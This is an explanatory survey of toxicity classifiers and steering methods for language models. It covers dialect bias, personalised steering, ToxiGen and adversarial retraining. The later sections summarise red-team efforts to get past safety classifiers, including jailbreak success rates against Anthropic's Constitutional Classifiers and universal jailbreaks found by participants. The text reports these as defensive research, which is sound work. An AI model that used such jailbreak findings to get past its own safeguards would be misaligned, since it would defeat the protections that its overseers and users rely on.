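To see how their changes had harmed the generators, Welbl and colleagues measured how well the generators predicted existing text. They used loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better. The unmodified generator predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered documents raised the loss more for the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest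 loss at first and the largest increase.

Before any filtering, the loss on tweets was 5.53 in AAE and 4.77 in White-aligned English, the comparison dialect. Perplexity was therefore about twice as high for AAE, and filtering widened the gap. AAE makes up only an estimated 0.07 per cent of the unmodified generator's training documents.

These results concern a classifier that selects training data, so they are only indirect evidence about steering. Loss is also a poor test of an output filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

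$$\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18. For choosing the best of four drafts, the team calculated small increases of between 0.09 and 0.13 for all groups. These don't show that the filter was fair, because a filter that rejected practically every text about women would also stay within the limit.

Xu and colleagues tested steering directly by applying PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments and a ten-draft filter to GPT-2 Medium. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in AAE, and on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention a minority identity. Because the paired tweets have roughly the same meaning, a difference in perplexity between the dialects must come mainly from the wording.

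PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets that mention an identity. With GeDi, perplexity on AAE was about three times as high as on White-aligned English without steering and about 400 times as high at the strongest setting shown. Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison because GeDi's recommended strength of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

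Such figures can exaggerate the harm to a user, since a few words that steering makes very unlikely can dominate the average. So the team also asked crowd workers to compare steered continuations with GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. All four methods produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style for AAE prompts than for White-aligned ones. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was White-aligned. The sample is small, and workers who don't know the dialect may misjudge its fluency, just as raters misjudge its toxicity.

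Perspective can also overstate a difference between dialects. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unmodified generator with tweets and, using Perspective, measured a toxicity probability of 0.72 for AAE and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect, and the average toxicity was almost identical, at 0.11 and 0.10. The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.02, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the ratings do not support the gap measured with Perspective.

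### Milder steering and better labels

The simplest response is to steer less strongly. In the GeDi results, this shrinks the gap between dialects, but the generator's original threefold gap remains and more toxic text gets through.

Another response is to correct the classifier's training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues, balanced toxic comments that mention protected groups with harmless comments about the same groups. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) uses the resulting classifier to choose which words to mask, so that group names are less likely to be masked. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), a small neural network trained on balanced data produced fewer false alarms on identity terms than Perspective. Perspective had trouble with tweets that describe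 discrimination, which are negative in tone but not abusive. The paper does not claim that its network is the better classifier overall.

Balancing mentions of identity doesn't correct wrong labels, which are the main problem with dialect. Zhou, Sap and colleagues found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) that existing methods of compensating for biased labels during training had limited success. Relabelling the data with a program that accounts for dialect worked better and weakened the link between AAE and toxicity, even though the new labels were synthetic. These experiments tested classifiers, so they don't show how much of the lost coverage a steered generator would recover.

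Two later methods apply the idea to generation. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) trains a classifier to be less biased about identity and uses the classifier's score to retrain the generator. It reports better detoxification than earlier methods. UDDIA, from *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), adjusts a small set of GPT-2 Large's parameters at each generation step, using PPLM's toxicity classifier and a second classifier for bias. One of its measures of bias is a difference in toxicity probability, which could shrink simply because the generator stopped writing about a group.

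### Languages other than English

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes the evidence for steering in several languages as limited. It mostly covers classifiers, which are usually adapted to a new language in one of two ways.

A multilingual encoder trained on English labels can classify text in other languages. Jigsaw tested this in a competition that supplied English training labels and evaluated the classifiers in six other languages. According to the survey, such transfer works unevenly across scripts and dialects, and worst where the encoder's pretraining included little text. The alternative, translating the text into English and using an English classifier, can be competitive, but translation can remove or introduce an insult, and it handles dialect and mixed-language sentences poorly.

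Generators may be most likely to write something toxic in these languages, where the classifier is least able to detect it. Dan and colleagues cite PolygloToxicityPrompts, which used 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and found that models' output tends to be more toxic in languages with less available text.

Steering with DExperts requires toxic and non-toxic comments in the target language to train its pair of models. According to the survey, building such pairs for languages with little data is impractical at scale. Differences in how models split words into tokens add to the difficulty, particularly when a text mixes scripts. Retraining a generator on human preferences has transferred between languages in some studies, though the results depend on how much data each language has. Dan and colleagues therefore recommend steering as an addition to data filtering and retraining.

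### Profiles of individual readers

Even with better labels, every reader gets the same definition of toxicity. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, July 2026) adjusts the steering to each reader without retraining the generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses data from PRISM, in which over 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100.

A reader's profile has six numbers, one for each of Perspective's categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. If $\rho_r$ is the reader's rating of reply $r$ and $\tau_c(r)$ is its Perspective score in category $c$, then

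$$s_c=\frac{\sum_r(1-\rho_r/100)\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r(1-\rho_r/100)}$$

The replies that a reader dislikes most count most toward that reader's sensitivity score. If two replies have insult scores of 0.40 and 0.02, a reader who rates them 20 and 90, respectively, gets an insult sensitivity of 0.36. A reader who rates them 90 and 20 gets 0.06.

The formula's result also depends on which replies a reader happened to see. Someone who received only replies with insult scores near 0.40 gets a sensitivity near 0.40, whatever ratings they gave. Coroi (2026), a member of the team, acknowledges this problem in the bachelor's thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*. One method in the thesis treats readers with high average values as tolerant and leaves their text unsteered, whereas a method in *Beyond a Global Norm* that chooses among finished drafts gives readers with high values the milder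 text.

### Classifier-guided and expert-based steering

The classifier-guided method resembles Reward-Augmented Decoding with six scores. Detoxify scores each likely next token $v$ in every category, and the program lowers the token's logit according to the reader's profile:

$$z'(v)=z(v)-\alpha\sum_c s_c\,\tau_c(v)$$

Here $\tau_c(v)$ is Detoxify's score for the text with $v$ added, and the program picks the token with the highest result. The chosen strength, $\alpha=10{,}000$, is large because it multiplies small numbers. With a sensitivity of 0.03 and a Detoxify score of 0.01 in one category, a token's logit falls by 3, which divides its odds by about 20. At a score of 0.5, the logit falls by 150, which effectively bans the token.

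The expert-based method uses the DExperts formula but trains no extra models. It runs the same generator three times, once normally, once with a context that encourages an acceptable style, and once with a context that encourages a toxic one. The category the reader is most sensitive to determines these two contexts. The method then adds 2.2 times the difference between the logits from the two contexts to the logits from the normal run.

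The error is the average absolute difference, over the six categories, between Perspective's scores for the new reply and its scores for the reply that the reader had rated highest for the same prompt. A reply that is milder than the reader's favourite therefore also adds to the error. In the main test, with 200 prompts and three runs, the classifier-guided method reduced the error by 33.6 per cent and the expert-based method by 28.9 per cent. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt reduced it the most, by 47.4 per cent.

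Most favourite replies are mild, so any general clean-up moves the text towards them and can reduce the error without adapting to the reader. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore checked whether each reader's largest reductions fell in that reader's most sensitive categories, and compared the result with randomly swapped profiles. The expert-based method and the added instructions did little better than chance. The classifier-guided method did better, but its adaptation to individual readers seems modest in Coroi's test, where the cosine similarity between reductions and profiles was 0.845 with the reader's own profile and 0.765 with somebody else's.

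### Fluency and personal thresholds

The team tuned both methods on separate runs, which show how fluency changes with steering strength. A negative figure means that the error grew.

| Method | Strength | Reduction in error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-guided | 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.38 |
| Classifier-guided | 5,000 | 27.8% | 2.45 |
| Classifier-guided | 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.62 |
| Classifier-guided | 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.49 |
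| Classifier-guided | 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.65 |
| Expert-based | 0.25 | −24.8% | 2.69 |
| Expert-based | 1.0 | −4.1% | 2.74 |
| Expert-based | 2.2 | 2.1% | 2.87 |

Beyond a strength of 10,000, the classifier-guided method loses fluency without reducing the error further. The expert-based method stays fluent but barely helps in this run, far from its 28.9 per cent in the main test. The results evidently vary widely between samples of prompts.

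Coroi also tried giving each reader a toxicity threshold for each category, set at the median Detoxify score of the replies that the reader had accepted. The method penalises a token only if it takes the text above that threshold, and the penalty grows with the square of the logarithm of the excess. It could change the reply to only about 13 per cent of prompts. It reduced error by 14.8 per cent on average, compared with 21.0 per cent for constant steering, but by 34.1 per cent on the 78 prompts where it could act. Constant steering also sometimes cleaned up text for readers who had been happy with it, which a threshold avoids. All of these variants slow generation, from about 31 tokens per second to between 13 and 15 with 20 candidates per token.

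### No reader judged the steered text

PRISM's participants are real people, but they rated other chatbots' replies before this research began, and neither they nor anyone else was asked to read the steered replies. The study used Perspective both to produce the readers' profiles and to score the results, so a reader's apparent sensitivity to identity attacks may partly reflect Perspective's bias against identity terms. PRISM's ratings also mainly concern helpfulness. In Coroi's analysis, the replies that readers accepted and rejected typically differed by only about 0.01 in Perspective score.

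The improvements are just as small in absolute terms. Coroi's constant steering reduced the average error from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference readers might not notice. She says that claiming a benefit to users would require a human study, and proposes asking people which replies they find too toxic.

A noticeable change can affect more than tone. Both works describe replies to the question "Is Islam a peaceful religion?" for a reader who is highly sensitive to identity attacks. The unsteered reply focused on conquest and violence, while the steered one emphasised compassion and tolerance. Steering lowered the Perspective score for identity attack from 0.28 to 0.06, but it also changed the answer to the question.

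## ToxiGen: hateful text that classifiers miss, and what retraining on it gained

A classifier that has learned to link minority groups with abuse flags harmless sentences that mention those groups and passes hateful ones that contain no offensive words. Steering with such a classifier does little about the hateful text it passes. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built a large training set to correct both errors. Two earlier teams had instead asked people to write texts that a classifier would misjudge, then retrained it on them.

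### Machine-written statements about 13 groups

Hateful statements without slurs are hard to collect from the web because many datasets are built from keyword searches. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write them. For each of 13 minority groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities, they collected harmless example sentences from news articles and blogs, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. Given several examples of one kind, GPT-3 usually wrote another of the same kind. The resulting dataset, ToxiGen, has 274,186 statements, and fewer than 2 per cent contain profanity or slurs.

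Each group has about as many statements from hateful prompts as from harmless ones. In this data, a group's name therefore barely helps predict the label, and a classifier can't reduce its loss by relying on the name alone.

Human raters checked 792 of the statements, with three raters for each. The majority believed that a human had written 90.5 per cent of the statements, and judged only 30.2 per cent to be harmful, although half of ToxiGen is labelled "toxic". The gap arises because each training statement was given the label of the prompt used to generate it. In a smaller comparison, people agreed with the label for 95 per cent of statements from harmless prompts but only 68 per cent of those from hateful ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, nearly a fifth of its labels are wrong.

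### Beam search with a classifier

About 14,000 of the statements come from a search called ALICE, which combines GPT-3 with HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language. Beam search develops several drafts side by side, in this case ten. At each step it extends every draft with likely next tokens and keeps the ten best results. ALICE ranks a candidate token $v$ after the prefix $x$ by

$$\text{score}(v)=\lambda_L\log P(v\mid x)+\lambda_C\log P(a\mid x,v)$$

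where $P(a\mid x,v)$ is HateBERT's probability that the extended text is non-toxic. Both weights were 0.5. Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.50 and another 0.20, and HateBERT's non-toxicity scores are 0.10 and 0.90. The words then score −1.50 and −0.86, so the less likely word ranks higher. Equal weights rank candidates exactly as FUDGE does at strength 1, but FUDGE commits to one token at a time, while beam search can still return to a draft that was in fifth place.

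Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this as a way to detoxify text, using 62 hateful prompts. People rated GPT-3's statements 3.75 on average without the classifier and 2.97 with it, on a scale from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). The share they judged toxic fell from 68 to 40 per cent. The sample is small, but the evidence is better than in most tests of steering because people did the grading and the prompts were meant to elicit hate without slurs. The same search can also be used to find a classifier's errors. HateBERT misclassified 26.4 per cent of statements written with ALICE and 16.8 per cent of those written without it.

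### Detection after retraining on ToxiGen

The team fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on part of ToxiGen, then tested them on three sets of human-written text. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
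|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (social media) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (written to mislead a classifier) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, human-checked part | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The paper's introduction reports improvements of 7 to 19 per cent on human-written text, but those are HateBERT's gains in percentage points, and RoBERTa gained only 5 to 9. Even after retraining, the classifiers put 29 to 46 per cent of the human-written pairs in the wrong order. They did far better on ToxiGen, so much of what they learned must be specific to GPT-3's statements.

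ALICE's statements were no more useful for training than the ones GPT-3 wrote without it. Retraining on the same amount of either kind raised AUC, averaged over both classifiers and the three human-written sets, from 0.56 to 0.61. Combining the two kinds raised it to 0.66, but also doubled the amount of data. These results all concern detection, so they don't show how much less hateful a generator's output would be if one of the retrained classifiers steered it.

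### Retraining against human opponents

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a BERT classifier trained on the comments from Jigsaw's Kaggle challenge. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. The team collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process twice. Workers could score up to five points and had two attempts at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

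As a control, the team trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class.

| Test set | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages written to get through | 0.0 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 |
| Other offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
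| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The original classifier scores zero by design, because the test contains only offensive messages that it had missed. In the control, training on the same number of ordinary messages helped much less, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. The missed messages contained less profanity, and recognising them as offensive more often required general knowledge or an understanding of the whole sentence.

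Retraining also increased false alarms on the Wikipedia comments. After three rounds, the classifier's recall on offensive text had risen from 82 to 86 per cent, but its precision had fallen from 85 to 71 per cent, so the share of flagged comments that were not offensive roughly doubled.

The progress didn't carry over to conversations. When workers could write replies instead of single messages, their average score against the latest classifier rose again to 2.89. An encouraging reply can be harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. Dinan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that also takes the conversation as input, which raised F1 on these replies from 59.0 to 66.4. The classifier in Constrained Discrete Diffusion probably also missed text that is harmful only in context.

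*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method on a larger scale, starting with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries, about 54 per cent of them hateful. These entries make up DynaHate, the dataset on which ToxiGen's classifiers were weakest. From the second round on, half the entries were minimal edits that turned a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse, so a classifier could not rely on vocabulary alone.

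| Classifier facing the annotators in | Entries it misjudged | F1 on round 1 test | F1 on round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

The F1 figures average the scores for the two classes. Retraining on the first round's entries doubled F1 on similar text but didn't improve it on the round 4 test. The next retraining produced nearly all the improvement on that test, and the last one added about one point, which is within the variation between training runs. The classifier retained what it had learned from earlier rounds.

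Retraining may still have been working when the second column levelled off, because the annotators were also getting better. They were moving towards subtler material, on which people agreed less (Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth). Over the last three rounds, the classifiers missed 18 per cent of threats but 55 per cent of texts that praised hateful people, groups or events.

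The results are much better on HateCheck, an outside test of 3,728 short texts that probe specific weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60 per cent for the first classifier to 95 per cent for the last. Perspective API, the best of four systems in an earlier evaluation, had reached 77 per cent. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck isn't fully independent, because the second round's instructions drew on many of the weaknesses it tests. They add that a high score rules out particular faults but doesn't establish general ability.

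Neither study establishes how long the gains would last against new attackers. People tried to fool Dinan and colleagues' final single-message classifier only in the dialogue task, and the published study by Vidgen and colleagues includes no attacks on a classifier trained on the fourth round.

### Steering methods and deliberate opponents

The toxicity tests of PPLM, MuCoLa, Reward-Augmented Decoding, GeDi, DExperts, Constrained Discrete Diffusion, SASA and embedding search used fixed prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts. None asked people to try to defeat the steering. The toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of ordinary web sentences, whose writers weren't trying to get past a classifier. Even its "challenging" prompts are only the ones that most reliably led older models to produce toxic text.

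Two tests come closer. The adversarial triggers in the PPLM experiment were real attacks, but a program had optimised them against plain GPT-2, not GPT-2 with PPLM. SecDecoding, which steers with a safety-tuned copy of a small model, was tested on a wide range of known jailbreaks. A fixed set of attacks is an easier test than a person who can adapt after each failed attempt. In the first round against Dinan and colleagues' classifier, people working this way earned more than 90% of the available points, although the classifier's F1 on ordinary test comments was 83.

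### Harmful text that isn't toxic

Better training data can't help with text that lies outside the definition of toxicity. Perspective's definition covers rude or disrespectful comments, so a classifier that follows it should give a low toxicity score to polite instructions for something dangerous.

Steering can slightly increase the share of harmful text that the classifier misses. Suppose that 10 per cent of a generator's output is toxic, 5 per cent is polite but dangerous, and 85 per cent is harmless. A perfect toxicity classifier would remove all the toxic text and, by Bayes' rule, leave the ratio of the other two kinds unchanged. The dangerous share would rise to 5/90, or 5.6 per cent.

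Papers use the terms differently, which can hide the problem. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, defines toxicity to include harmful content as well as insults and hate. It also describes LifeTox, a dataset built from two Reddit forums to help detect advice that is harmful but not openly so. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a calmly worded request for help with stealing a car as a "toxic prompt", but labels it as illegal activity and economic harm rather than hateful or violent content.

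A low toxicity score therefore doesn't show that an answer is safe. SASA's success on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, was measured by Perspective's score, which could fall even if the answers became more useful to a criminal. A grader has to match the kind of harm being studied. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared several automatic graders, including Perspective, Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, using 600 chatbot responses that two annotators had labelled as harmful or not. The researchers chose the Moderation API, partly because its policies matched the categories in their data.

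Developers can of course train a classifier on a broader definition, but its score then no longer measures toxicity.

### A safeguard outside the generator

Steering leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, so whoever runs the generator can leave the steering out, however good the classifier is. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can make sure that every user's text passes through the classifier. Once people can download the generator, the safeguard works only if they choose to run it.

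Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop text instead of steering it, give an idea of how much protection can depend on a layer outside the model. In a test reported in Anthropic's 2025 announcement, 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent of the time against the same model with the classifiers in place.

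### Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) define harm by subject, so a polite answer can still count as harmful. Anthropic's tests concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model produce examples of each, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. After every token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the program cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

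In the first trial of this system, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that obtains detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. In a public demonstration of the system in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to defeat it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

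The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each reply together with its prompt. A linear classifier on the generator's own vectors checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a separate, larger classifier. Training the linear classifier raises the question of what to do with prefixes. FUDGE gives every prefix the label of the whole text, which suits steering, because steering needs a forecast. A classifier that stops text should instead leave a harmless opening alone, even if some texts with that opening turn out badly. The new training loss therefore weights position $t$ by

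$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's logit for "harmful", averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ was set to 1. If a harmful text has logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. The classifier can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless text, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm very costly.

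The next table compares four designs. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Queries refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
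| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear classifier, then a larger one | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in added computation is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) puts it at roughly 1 per cent of the computation used to run the chat model. The gain in security is less certain, because the counts are so small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The designs also protected different chat models, and the rewards and questions changed between trials. Anthropic reports a refusal rate 87 per cent lower than the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but it is about a third lower than that of the oldest design in the table.

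No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because none were found in the third design's trial either, and experts working outside that trial later found some with considerable effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists as future work using the classifier's signals in the sampling of each token, which would let the system steer text instead of stopping it.
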